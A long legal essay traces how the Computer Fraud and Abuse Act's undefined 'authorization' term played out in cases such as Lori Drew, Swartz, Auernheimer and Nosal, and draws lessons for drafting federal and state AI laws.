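# What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act teaches about drafting AI laws

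## The anti-hacking law and the AI laws compared with it

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Congress passed its first version in 1984, rewrote it in 1986 and has widened it several times since. The Act makes seven kinds of conduct a crime, including taking information from a computer without permission, damaging a computer and trafficking in passwords, and it also lets victims sue. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris 2023), a primer for Congress, points out that the Act never uses the word "hacking". Whether someone has violated the Act nearly always depends on whether they had "authorization" to use the computer, a term the Act does not define. For decades prosecutors and courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms or an employer's policy was a federal crime. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act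 in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) but left some questions open.

Legislators writing AI laws must now decide, as the CFAA's drafters did, whom to bind, which words to define, what intent to require, and how to treat people who probe systems to fix them. The CFAA is a useful comparison because there are forty years of evidence about the consequences of its drafters' choices.

### Why Congress acted

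Many accounts of the anti-hacking law begin with the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, mistakes it for a game and almost starts a world war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked his advisers whether the plot was possible. Congress had been looking into computer crime since the 1970s, so the film probably sped up the law more than it caused it.

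Prosecutors had trouble applying theft law to copied data, because that law grew up around owners who had lost something, and an owner whose data is copied still has the original. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the 1986 bill, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), quotes a Justice Department official complaining of having to fit the "square peg of computer fraud into the round hole of theft". Congress responded in the 1984 law with three offences: obtaining national security information, obtaining financial records from banks or credit bureaus, and getting into a government computer and using, changing, destroying or disclosing what was there. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, the law also let prosecutors bring cases that involved no interstate telephone call.

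Before the government-computer offence became law, senators knew it was too broad. Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy objected that, read literally, it covered disclosing any information in a government computer, even documents that the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release. An employee unsure of the limits of his authority would risk prison by answering a request for such documents. The Senate unanimously approved their amendment to narrow the offence. The House never acted on it, and Congress passed the original text attached to an appropriations resolution in the rush to adjourn.

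By 1986 the committee had more evidence, including the case of the "414 Gang", adolescents who broke into a computer at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in 1983 and could have altered patients' radiation doses. Some people urged the committee to write "as sweeping a Federal statute as possible", but it confined the law to cases with a compelling federal interest, meaning those involving computers of the government or certain financial institutions, or crimes that crossed state lines.

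### § 1030(a)(2), element by element

Prosecutors charge § 1030(a)(2) more often than any other provision of the Act. In the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2015), it covers people who deliberately get into a computer "without authorization", and people who have some permission but go beyond it, which the Act calls "exceeds authorized access". They commit the offence if they obtain financial records, information from a federal agency or, most broadly, "information from any protected computer". Suppose a hospital clerk, curious about a neighbour, opens the neighbour's file on her work computer.

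She has certainly accessed a computer. "Access" is not among the twelve terms the Act defines, but logging in and opening a file would count under any ordinary meaning of the word.

She has also obtained information, since reading it is enough. The Justice Department worried in 1986 that it might have to prove that a defendant had carried data off, and the committee replied that "mere observation of the data" was enough. Ten years later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996) gave the same interpretation.

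The offense requires intent. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced "knowingly" in the 1984 text with "intentionally" to protect people who get in by mistake. Someone who signs on to a terminal and wanders into the wrong file has knowingly signed on, and a jury might infer that he was practically certain such a mistake could happen. Under "intentionally", entering without permission has to be his conscious objective. The committee expected anyone who got in by accident to leave at once, and thought prosecution fair if he deliberately stayed. The change helps the careless user but not the clerk, because the intent requirement applies only to the access. As Berris explains, citing a Tenth Circuit decision, the government need not prove that she meant to defraud anyone or to use what she read.

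The Act doesn't define "without authorization". It defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". But someone still has to decide whether the clerk is entitled to a file because her password opens it, or only if hospital policy allows her reason for looking.

The 1984 text covered a person who had permission to use a computer and used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". This purpose-based limit would cover a clerk who was allowed to open files only for treatment or billing and opened them for another reason. In 1986 Congress replaced those words with "exceeds authorized access", and the committee's report gives two accounts of why. The main text presents the new phrase as a simplification of a "cumbersome" one, which suggests that the meaning stayed the same, and calls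 the new definitions "self-explanatory". In additional views printed at the end, Mathias and Leahy welcomed the removal of "one of the murkier grounds of liability", under which the same access might be legitimate in some circumstances and criminal in others that were hard to tell apart. They were discussing the government-computer offence, so their remark does not settle what the phrase means in § 1030(a)(2). Lawyers on either side could quote the report, and the federal appeals courts eventually split over the phrase's meaning.

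The committee may have expected computer owners to supply the missing content. Its report encouraged them to write "clear statements of the scope of authority" for their users, but the bill did not require them to.

### How "protected computer" grew

In 1986 the clerk would not have violated § 1030(a)(2), even without authorization, because a hospital file is not a financial record. Later amendments gradually removed that kind of protection.

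| Year | What Congress wrote | What came within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Offences tied to national security secrets, financial records and government computers | A narrow set of machines and files |
| 1986 | "Federal interest computer", for new fraud and damage offences | Government and bank computers, and crimes using computers in more than one state |
| 1994 | For the damage offence, a computer "used in interstate commerce or communication" | Attacks on such computers from within the same state |
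| 1996 | "Protected computer", including any "used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication"; § 1030(a)(2) extended to information on all of them, if the conduct involved an interstate or foreign communication | Private computers generally |
| 2001 | Adds "a computer located outside the United States" that affects American commerce or communication | Foreign machines |
| 2008 | "Used in or affecting" commerce; drops the condition about an interstate or foreign communication | Information taken without any communication across a state line |
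| 2020 | Adds computers in voting systems | Election equipment |

Each step had a sensible reason. Before 1994, a hacker who attacked telephone switches in his own state could disrupt calls across the country and escape federal law. The 1994 repair accidentally dropped government and bank computers that were not used in interstate communications, so Congress had to amend the law again in 1996. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that by then a 16-year-old in Britain had hacked into an Air Force laboratory in New York, and that transport, power and telecommunications ran on computers that § 1030(a)(2) did not protect.

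Courts now read "protected computer" to include any computer connected to the internet, including smart appliances and fitness trackers. Congress has not changed the definition of "exceeds authorized access" since 1986. Its drafters had in mind banks and federal agencies, which have supervisors and staff rules, but it now governs how anyone may use almost any computer belonging to someone else. Berris finds that authorization is the only element of § 1030(a)(2) that seems to limit the offence significantly. The broader reading of "protected computer" has therefore made the scope of the offence depend far more on the 1986 definition.

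The committee's treatment of government employees shows how easily this happens. In 1986 it deliberately excluded employees who exceed their access to their own department's computers from the offence of trespassing on government computers, because it thought workplace discipline was more suitable than prosecution, especially where a department had no clear way of marking who could see what. In 1996 the committee called the lack of a penalty for employees who abuse their access a "gap", and closed it by adding federal agency information to § 1030(a)(2). Its 1996 report did not address its earlier concern about unclear rules.

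### Penalties and the private lawsuit

A first offence under § 1030(a)(2) is normally a misdemeanour, with up to a year in prison. It becomes a felony, with up to five years, if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, the information was worth more than $5,000, or the offence furthered any other crime or tort. A tort is a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy, so conduct that would otherwise lead only to a lawsuit can turn a misdemeanour into a felony. A further offence after a conviction under the Act carries up to ten years. The maximum fine for an individual is usually $100,000 for the misdemeanour and $250,000 for the felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. Other parts of the Act carry much longer sentences, up to life imprisonment for someone who intentionally damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

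Congress added the private claim, § 1030(g), in 1994. Anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation can sue for compensation and a court order, generally within two years. The violation must now involve one of five things: losses of at least $5,000 in a year, interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, or damage to a federal computer used for justice, defence or national security. For a business the $5,000 route is probably the easiest, because "loss" includes the cost of responding to the offence and assessing the damage. An exclusion added in 2001 matters for the comparison with AI. Nobody can use § 1030(g) to sue over the negligent design of hardware or software, so a victim can sue the intruder but not the company whose badly designed program let the intruder in.

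Most of the published decisions interpreting § 1030 come from civil suits, according to Berris, who cites Orin Kerr's textbook on computer crime. Courts also hold that the same words must mean the same thing in a lawsuit and in a prosecution, so private disputes can settle the scope of a crime. An employer might sue a former employee over company files and ask for a broad reading of "authorization". The judge is dealing with a disloyal employee and has no prison sentence to consider. If she accepts the broad reading and an appeals court affirms, prosecutors in that region can rely on the ruling. Something close to this happened in 2006, when the Seventh Circuit found in a civil case that a man had lost his authorization by breaching his duty of loyalty to his employer. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, lists civil liability among the law's notable features, along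 with its breadth and "open-textured language".

### Three kinds of AI law

AI has no single statute like the CFAA. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list current to August 3, 2026, lists dozens of federal bills and shows one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual sexual images. Three kinds of law are relevant to the problems the CFAA raised.

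One kind of AI law puts duties on the companies that build the most capable models. State examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A federal example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The federal bill would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit. Frontier developers of any size would have to report critical safety incidents. Civil penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that provision, penalties would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

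Another kind of AI law sets who is liable when an AI system does harm. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make developers and deployers (those who put a system to use) liable for harm that their systems cause to consumers or businesses, and would create a federal right to sue. Steptoe describes it as covering AI systems in general, so it would presumably cover an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as browsing or running code) that broke into a company's network. The AI Agent Accountability Act also belongs to this group. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give some developers immunity from civil suits if they met certain conditions.

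The remaining kind forbids making or having a harmful tool, even if no one has used it yet. The CFAA has a limited version of this in its ban on trafficking in passwords, which requires an intent to defraud. Among the AI bills, the AI Labeling Act of 2026 would require labels on AI-generated content and prohibit designing or producing products meant to strip or fake them. The ban would apply to a lone programmer as well as to AI companies. According to Steptoe's summary, it would be enforced through civil actions by the Attorney General, state attorneys general or certain AI providers, so it is milder than a criminal offence, and it doesn't cover mere possession. The bill has exemptions related to education, nonprofit libraries, archives and AI providers' internal use. A researcher who built a label-stripper to test the labels would presumably need one of these exemptions.

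The CFAA caused trouble because it combined an undefined central word, a reach that kept growing, prison terms, and private plaintiffs with reasons to push for broad readings. The AI proposals share these features to different degrees. The FRONTIER Act's main duties fall on a few companies that can hire lawyers and put questions to a regulator, so a vague phrase should do less harm there than in a law that binds everyone. Its reach could still grow, since a Commerce Department official could update the coverage thresholds without a new vote in Congress. The AI LEAD Act would leave much of its meaning to private lawsuits, as § 1030(g) did, though Steptoe's summary mentions no criminal offence that a broad civil reading could expand. Bans on tools look closest to the CFAA because they bind everyone and depend on what a tool is for. If the analogy is sound, its lessons should apply most strongly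 to tool bans and to break-ins by AI agents, where the CFAA already applies, and least to the duties of large developers.

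## Vagueness, overbreadth and prosecutorial discretion

Critics of the CFAA tend to call it vague, overbroad and open to abuse by prosecutors all at once, but these are separate faults, and fixing one can make another worse. A law against "improper" use of work computers would be vague, because nobody could say in advance what it covered. Replacing it with a ban on all personal use would make the law clear but overbroad, because a worker who checked the weather would be a criminal. If prosecutors then promised to charge only people who sold company secrets, most workers would be safe only as long as prosecutors kept that promise.

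### The legal tests

The constitutional guarantee of due process forbids vague criminal laws. Under the test set out in *United States of America v. Lori Drew* (2009), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a criminal law fails if ordinary people cannot understand what it forbids or if its wording encourages arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers arbitrary enforcement the more important problem, so a legislature must give police, prosecutors and juries at least minimal guidelines.

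A law is vague if nobody can tell what it prohibits, even when the facts are known. In the case of the hospital clerk described earlier, the law would be vague if nobody could tell whether it matters that she opened her neighbour's file out of curiosity. Jurors might struggle to decide whether curiosity was her motive, but that is a difficulty with the evidence and doesn't by itself make the law vague.

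Congress may pass sweeping criminal laws, and breadth alone does not make them unconstitutional except when they restrict speech. Under the First Amendment, a court can strike down a law that punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the law's legitimate reach, a test the Supreme Court set in *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973). A defendant can make this challenge even if the government could lawfully punish what he himself did, because other people may keep quiet rather than risk prosecution. Outside speech cases, a defendant generally has to argue that the law is vague as applied to his own conduct, not somebody else's.

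Under the rule of lenity, a court left with real doubt about what a criminal law means adopts the reading that favours the defendant. This narrows the law without striking it down. Larkin (2013), in *Reasonably Construing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to Avoid Overcriminalization*, a Heritage Foundation paper, defends the rule on the grounds that it protects blameless people who are not in court but whom a broad reading would cover. Lenity doesn't help when a law is too broad but its meaning is clear.

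### Lori Drew

In 2006 Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, and others set up a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy. According to the indictment, they used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter, and then told her, in the boy's name, that the world would be better without her. Megan killed herself soon afterwards.

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles County, where MySpace kept its servers, charged Drew with conspiracy and three felony counts under § 1030(a)(2). They argued that MySpace authorized people to use its site only if they followed its terms of service, which banned false registration details and photographs posted without the subject's consent. Because Drew had broken those terms, they said, her access was unauthorized. The charges were felonies, each carrying up to five years in prison, because prosecutors said she had acted to inflict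 emotional distress, a tort. The jury deadlocked on conspiracy, acquitted her of the felonies and convicted her of three misdemeanours.

Judge George Wu set the convictions aside in August 2009, although he agreed with the prosecutors that the Act's wording could cover a breach of a website's terms of service. He reasoned that a website's owner may set conditions on its use and can state them in those terms. Reading a web page was enough to satisfy the other elements of the offence.

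He found the result unconstitutionally vague because the Act gives people no notice that breaking a contract can be a crime, and users couldn't tell which breaches counted. MySpace's terms prohibited chain letters, gambling and covering up banner advertisements. They also let the company decide "in its sole discretion" what content was forbidden and change the terms by posting a notice, so MySpace was in effect defining the crime. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Lori Drew Criminal Case Ends With a Whimper*, agreed with the outcome because restrictions in user agreements lack the precision that criminal law requires.

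A court could remove much of this uncertainty by holding that every deliberate breach of a website's terms violates the Act. But the Act would then cover a lonely person who lied about his height, a parent who advertised her daughter's Girl Scout cookies, and Megan herself, who was a year below MySpace's minimum age. This reading would be overbroad, and it would still be vague because prosecutors could choose among these people without any standard from Congress. They would not have to show that the website had lost money or even complained, and MySpace had not complained about Drew.

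The government replied that the Act's intent requirement solved the problem. Judge Wu disagreed, because the government thought any conscious breach of the terms met that requirement, which excluded hardly anyone. He thought the felony version was different, since it required a further crime or tort that would normally have its own intent requirement. This distinction is probably the most useful part of the ruling for a drafter, because an intent requirement narrows a law much more if the defendant must intend a harm than if he need only intend to break a rule. The ruling did not bind other courts, however, so prosecutors elsewhere could still try the same theory.

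### Aaron Swartz

The case of Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, is more about punishment than vagueness. In autumn 2010 he began secretly downloading articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News puts the total at more than four million. *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013), a review of MIT's part in the case, describes how staff found his laptop connected to a switch in a network closet. Prosecutors alleged that when MIT and JSTOR blocked his computer, he changed the addresses that identified it and kept downloading.

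In July 2011 the Department of Justice's *Alleged Hacker Charged with Stealing Over Four Million Documents from MIT Network* (2011) announced four charges against Aaron Swartz: wire fraud, computer fraud, unlawfully obtaining information from a protected computer and recklessly damaging one. It gave the maximum penalty as 35 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The 35 years match the sum of the separate maximums, twenty years for wire fraud and five for each of the three charges under the CFAA. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Superseding Indictment* (2012) charged the same four offences in thirteen felony counts. Swartz's trial was due in April 2013. He killed himself that January, aged 26, and Abelson and colleagues write that only he knew why.

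No jury or appeals court judged the theory that Aaron Swartz's access was unauthorized. It was probably stronger than the theory against Lori Drew, because evading a block looks more like hacking than lying on a registration form does. The case is better evidence about prosecutorial discretion. Prosecutors had four ways to charge one course of downloading, and could multiply the counts by dividing it into episodes. Carmen Ortiz, the US Attorney, said after Swartz's death that her office would have recommended six months in a low-security setting. A judge probably wouldn't have imposed anything close to the maximum, but a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty still has to take seriously the difference between six months and several decades, which prosecutors largely control.

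Narrowing the CFAA would not have removed that power, because wire fraud, a separate and much older offence, accounted for 20 of the original 35 years.

### Andrew Auernheimer

In 2010 AT&T provided mobile data for Apple's iPad. To save customers some typing, its servers filled in their email addresses on the login page. *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (Chagares, 2014) explains that the server chose which email address to show by reading the iPad's SIM card number in the page's web address. Daniel Spitler changed one digit of the number and got somebody else's email address. He wrote a program to repeat this, Auernheimer helped him refine it, and in three days they collected 114,000 addresses. Auernheimer gave the list to a reporter at the news site Gawker, which published a story about the flaw and showed only a few redacted addresses.

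Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and with conspiring to violate § 1030(a)(2). They made the conspiracy charge a felony by alleging that the conduct furthered a violation of New Jersey's computer crime law, which punishes unauthorized access followed by disclosure of the data. Much the same access therefore counted under both laws, and the main additional fact was that he had passed the list to someone else. A jury convicted him on both counts, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

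The Third Circuit vacated Auernheimer's convictions in April 2014 because he had been tried in the wrong state. He had been in Arkansas, Spitler in California, and the servers in Texas and Georgia. Auernheimer left prison the day of the ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *3rd Circuit frees email hacker 'weev'*.

The court did not decide whether someone accesses a computer "without authorization" by guessing web addresses on a public server, though Chagares hinted at an answer in a footnote about the New Jersey law. Under that law, prosecutors had to prove that the men got round a password or a barrier in the code, and he noted that they had offered no evidence of one. The program had collected what AT&T "unintentionally published". But AT&T's registration page accepted only browsers that identified themselves as iPads, and Spitler had changed his browser's settings to pass as one. A definition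 of "authorization" should settle questions such as whether this check counts as a barrier. Auernheimer spent about a year in prison under an Act that did not settle it, and the ruling left it open for anyone who found a similar flaw later.

### What a year of court filings shows

These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they are weak evidence of how people ordinarily use the Act. For better evidence, Jonathan Mayer studied filings from 2012 in *Cybercrime Litigation* (2016). He searched two legal databases, added charging documents from Justice Department announcements, and read and labelled about 600 filings by hand. The final dataset has 325 civil pleadings and 106 criminal charging documents, covering 133 defendants. He sometimes counted several pleadings from one lawsuit, so these totals cannot be used to compare the number of lawsuits with the number of prosecutions.

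Few of the civil cases involved what most people would call hacking. About 73 per cent of the pleadings concerned business disputes. Half were against employees, consultants or contractors, and only 12 per cent were against strangers. In 30 per cent of them, defendants had allegedly bypassed some technical protection, most often with a stolen password.

The criminal cases were more mixed. Employees, consultants and contractors made up 48 per cent of defendants, and 49 per cent of all defendants had not bypassed any technical barrier. Prosecutors were more selective than private plaintiffs about which parts of the Act they used.

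| Part of § 1030 | Civil pleadings that named a provision (202) | Criminal defendants (133) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information, (a)(2)(C) | 67% | 47% |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | 55% | 18% |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | 24% | 37% |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | 27% | 7% |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | 48% | 0% |
| More than one provision | 70% | 25% |

Another 123 civil pleadings cited the Act without naming any provision. That fits the view that private plaintiffs treat the Act as a general claim against misbehaviour involving a computer.

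Prosecutors' restraint may have been partly tactical. Mayer found that many cases charged as intentional damage, which carries up to ten years in prison, better fitted the offence of taking information. He also found, in figures covering a longer period, that most convicted defendants received no prison sentence, while the average term for those imprisoned had roughly tripled in a decade. He infers that most of the cases were minor, which is plausible, though guilty pleas and clean records could also explain some of the light sentences.

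Mayer is an open critic of the Act and took part in the litigation over both Swartz and Auernheimer. His counts still partly support the government, since about half the defendants had bypassed a technical barrier. He also reports that prosecutors rarely charged ordinary consumers, journalists or security researchers. But charging documents cannot show whom prosecutors threatened or chose not to charge, so they are only indirect evidence of how prosecutors used their discretion.

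### The case for a broad law, and Aaron's Law

The best argument for breadth is that insiders can misuse access they need for their work. A police officer needs a password to the records database, so a password can't stop him from looking up a former girlfriend. Larkin, who favours a narrow reading, concedes that it would not cover an employee who opens a business plan to sell it to a rival, or who snoops through colleagues' medical files. In Mayer's data, 21 defendants had misused valid access to government systems, and 12 of them worked in law enforcement. Other federal charges may not fit such cases, because trade secret law does not protect government records.

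Justice Department officials accepted that a law broad enough for these cases might also cover trivial ones. One official, David Bitkower, told a Senate subcommittee in 2015 that the department had "no interest in prosecuting such harmless acts" as checking baseball scores at work. The Supreme Court gave little weight to such assurances in *Van Buren*, and the department announced a firmer charging policy in 2022. The assurances also did not bind private plaintiffs. Congress could have written a separate offence for officials who misuse government databases, which would have covered the police officer but not someone checking baseball scores at work.

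After Swartz's death, some members of Congress tried to narrow the Act and others tried to broaden it. A draft that circulated in the House Judiciary Committee in 2013 would have made it a crime to exceed authorized access and obtain "non-public information". Larkin objected that the draft did not define the phrase, which might mean anything not printed in a newspaper, or only information that a person could get by hacking.

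Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden proposed Aaron's Law the same year. It would have removed the phrase "exceeds authorized access", reduced penalties, and required prosecutors to show that the defendant knowingly bypassed a technical or physical barrier meant to keep people out. Under that test, the case against Drew would have failed and the one against Auernheimer would have been doubtful. Swartz might still have faced trial because he had allegedly evaded blocks. The police officer with a valid password would have escaped liability, which was the prosecutors' main worry. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in 2015, but Congress never passed it.

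### The same faults in an AI law

Courts applying constitutional doctrine will probably correct fewer drafting mistakes in AI law than in criminal law. They tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, as it is for most duties in the FRONTIER Act, and they apply the rule of lenity to criminal statutes. Legislators therefore have more reason to fix the wording themselves.

An AI law that punished anyone who used a model "in violation of the developer's usage policy" would be vague and would repeat the problem in Drew's case. Companies write these policies to protect themselves and can revise them whenever they like, so a novelist who asks for a realistic poisoning scene might become an offender after a policy change. The legislature could avoid this by listing the forbidden acts in the statute and leaving the company's remaining rules to contract law.

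A ban on possessing any model that can find and exploit software flaws could be clear if it named a test and a passing score, but it would still cover a hospital security team that used such a model to check the hospital's own network. More precise wording would not protect the team, which would need an exemption or a requirement that the user intend harm. If the law also banned publishing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, it could cover news articles and conference talks, and the First Amendment overbreadth test would become relevant.

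Discretion would matter most where penalties multiply. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if a developer left five required items out of its safety framework for 100 days, an enforcer could seek up to $100 million by treating the omissions as one violation, or up to $500 million by counting them as five. The company might settle to avoid the larger penalty, even if it thought it had a good defence. A rule for counting violations, or a cap on the total penalty for one course of conduct, would limit that pressure without relying on the enforcer's restraint.

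## How appeals courts split over "authorization"

Suppose an employee is leaving for a competitor. On her last day, she logs in with her own password and copies the client list from a database she uses every day. She may have broken her contract or stolen a trade secret. For most of the two decades before 2021, whether she had also violated the CFAA depended on which federal circuit she worked in and what her employer's handbook said.

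Each federal appeals court, or circuit, binds the trial courts in its region. When circuits read a statute differently, only Congress or the Supreme Court can impose a single meaning. Neither did so for "authorization" until the Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in *Van Buren*.

### Disloyalty as the end of permission

Jacob Citrin scouted properties for a group of real estate companies, which lent him a laptop. According to their complaint, he decided to go into business for himself, in breach of his contract, and wiped the laptop before returning it. The deleted files included evidence of his misconduct. He used a program that overwrote them so nobody could recover them, and the companies had no copies.

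In *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin* (2006), Judge Richard Posner held for the Seventh Circuit that the suit could go ahead. He relied on agency law, which requires people who act on someone else's behalf to be loyal to them. Citrin's only right to use the laptop came from his position as an agent. He lost that right when he decided to destroy the files, so he was "without authorization", like an outsider.

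Posner admitted that "exceeding authorized access" might seem a better description of what Citrin did, and called the difference between the two phrases "paper thin". But the damage provision he was applying covered only people who acted without authorization, so that description would not have helped the employer. The agency theory that later courts argued about was an additional ground for reviving the suit, since Posner had already found that loading the erasure program could violate another part of the same provision.

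Employers' lawyers noticed it immediately. The law firm Proskauer told clients in *Exiting Employee's Deletion of Important Computer Files Creates Federal Law Liability* that they had a potential new tool against malicious departing employees.

The theory's weakness is that a change in an employee's state of mind is enough to end his permission. Christopher Brekka worked for LVRC Holdings, which ran an addiction treatment centre in Nevada. While negotiating to buy a stake in the business, he emailed company documents to himself and his wife, including a financial statement and patient admissions reports. After the talks failed and he left, LVRC sued, relying on *Citrin*. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), Judge Sandra Ikuta rejected the argument. She found nothing in the Act to support LVRC's view that Brekka's permission would have ended once he changed from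 loyal employee to disloyal competitor. She reasoned that an employee whose employer had not withdrawn his access would have no reason to know that breaching a duty under state law was a federal crime.

The Fourth Circuit later added, in *WEC Carolina Energy Solutions v. Miller* (2012), that under Posner's reasoning a worker who checked sports scores against company policy would instantly lose all authority to use the computer. This criticism is a little unfair to Posner, who cited a rule about serious breaches of loyalty, but the Act contains no standard for deciding which breaches are serious.

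### Written terms as the limit

The First Circuit had relied on a contract instead. EF, a student travel company, published its tour prices on a public website. Former EF employees founded a rival, Explorica, which hired the consulting firm Zefer to write a scraper, a program that automatically visits web pages and records their contents. The scraper sent more than 30,000 queries and collected two years of prices, which Explorica then undercut by an average of five per cent.

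Anyone could look up the same prices by hand. But Philip Gormley, an Explorica vice president, had signed a confidentiality agreement when he worked for EF. It covered any information whose disclosure "might reasonably be construed to be contrary to the interests of EF", and he had apparently used inside knowledge of EF's tour codes to help Zefer. In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Explorica, Inc* (2001), Judge Frank Coffin concluded that Explorica had probably exceeded its authorized access because of that agreement. He upheld a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues.

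This stretches the contract, which limited what Gormley could disclose or use but not which pages of a public website he could open. Coffin accepted that a patient visitor could in theory have worked out the codes, which appeared in the site's web addresses.

About thirteen months later, the same court considered the position of Zefer, which had run the program but had not signed the agreement. The trial judge had ruled against both companies because scraping went beyond the "reasonable expectations" of EF and its ordinary users. In *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Zefer Corporation*, Chief Judge Michael Boudin (2003) rejected that test as highly imprecise and likely to produce litigation. He reasoned that a website owner who objects to scrapers can easily write a ban, and that an explicit ban could establish a lack of authorization. EF had not written one, so Boudin kept the injunction against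 Zefer only to stop it from helping Explorica.

The EF cases were civil suits, but the Fifth Circuit soon used similar reasoning to uphold a criminal conviction. Dimetriace John, an account manager at Citigroup, took information on at least 76 corporate accounts and gave it to her half-brother, who worked with others to make fraudulent charges using some of it. Citigroup's systems let her view everything she took. In *United States v. John*, Judge Priscilla Owen (2010) held that Citigroup had given her access for limited purposes and that she knew from training that its policy prohibited misuse.

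Owen cautiously held that limits on use can count "at least" when the user knows, or should know, that they are using their access to commit a crime. She also doubted that breaking an agreement like Gormley's should lead to criminal punishment. Her condition protects the worker who reads sports news, but it is hard to find in the Act. Under § 1030(a)(2), furthering another crime already turns a misdemeanour into a felony, so it would be odd if it also decided whether there was an offence at all.

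The Eleventh Circuit did not require that condition in a case later the same year. *Prying by Former Bureaucrat* (2011), a post on the law blog CYB3RCRIM3, quotes the facts at length. Roberto Rodriguez answered telephone enquiries for the Social Security Administration and could look up anyone's address, date of birth and income. The agency allowed searches only for business reasons, and repeated this in training sessions, office notices and a daily banner on every screen. Rodriguez had refused to sign forms acknowledging the policy, asking a supervisor, "Why give the government rope to hang me?" He looked up 17 people, including his ex-wife and several women from a church study group. He opened one woman's record 65 times and arrived unannounced at her door in another state.

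In *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010), Judge William Pryor upheld Rodriguez's conviction and 12-month prison sentence. Pryor held that the employer's policy determined what Rodriguez was entitled to obtain, and Rodriguez had admitted that the searches were not part of his duties. It did not matter that he had not defrauded anyone or made any money.

These facts probably supported the policy theory better than those of any other case, since the rule was clear, the data was sensitive and at least one of the women was frightened. But the court's reasoning did not depend on them. A Florida company soon cited the ruling against a former employee who had sued it for wrongful termination. The company alleged that she had violated the Act by checking Facebook and sending personal email at work. A federal trial court dismissed the claim even though *Rodriguez* was binding there, so judges could limit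 the ruling, but the employee still had to defend herself.

### Forbidden data, whatever the purpose

David Nosal left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They used their own logins to download names and contact details from the firm's confidential database. They had permission to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose what was in it. Prosecutors charged Nosal under § 1030(a)(4), the fraud provision, with helping them exceed their authorized access.

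The trial judge first let these charges stand, then dismissed them after *Brekka*. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel restored them in *United States v. Nosal* (2011). A year later, eleven judges of the same court reheard the appeal (en banc review) and threw the charges out again, nine to two.

In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), Chief Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the majority that the definition of "exceeds authorized access" could be read two ways. The narrow reading covers an employee who may see only product information but opens the customer lists. The broad reading also covers an employee who may use the customer lists for her job but sends them to a competitor. The government based its argument for the broad reading on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain", which it took to mean "in that manner" and therefore to include limits on use. Kozinski replied that "so" would still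 have a meaning under the narrow reading. For example, an employee who may view a database on screen but evades security measures and copies it to a thumb drive obtains the data in a manner he is not entitled to.

The grammatical arguments on both sides are inconclusive, and Kozinski's stronger argument was about consequences. The same definition of "exceeds authorized access" applies to § 1030(a)(2)(C), which requires no intent to defraud. If violating a use policy were enough for liability, a worker who did a sudoku on an office computer could be a criminal. Congress had not clearly chosen that result, so Kozinski applied the rule of lenity and adopted the narrow reading, under which the phrase covers violations of restrictions on access to information but not of restrictions on its use.

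Judge Barry Silverman, dissenting, objected that the case had nothing to do with sudoku. He argued that the indictment described people who knowingly took their employer's data to defraud it, and that the fraud provision could reach only people like that. He compared them to a car buyer who may take a vehicle round the block for a test drive but may not drive it to Mexico on a drug run. The comparison is fair, because people ordinarily understand permission this way. But Congress wrote one definition for offences with very different mental states, so a reading that does little harm in the fraud offence makes the information offence enormously broad.

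Three more circuits adopted the narrow reading. In *WEC Carolina*, a departing employee allegedly downloaded his employer's documents and used them in a presentation to a customer on behalf of a competitor, which won the business. Company policy forbade him to use the information without authorization or put it on a personal computer, but he had been allowed to open the files, so the Fourth Circuit found no violation. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *Royal Truck & Trailer Sales v. Kraft* (2020), where two salespeople had emailed themselves confidential information before joining a rival.

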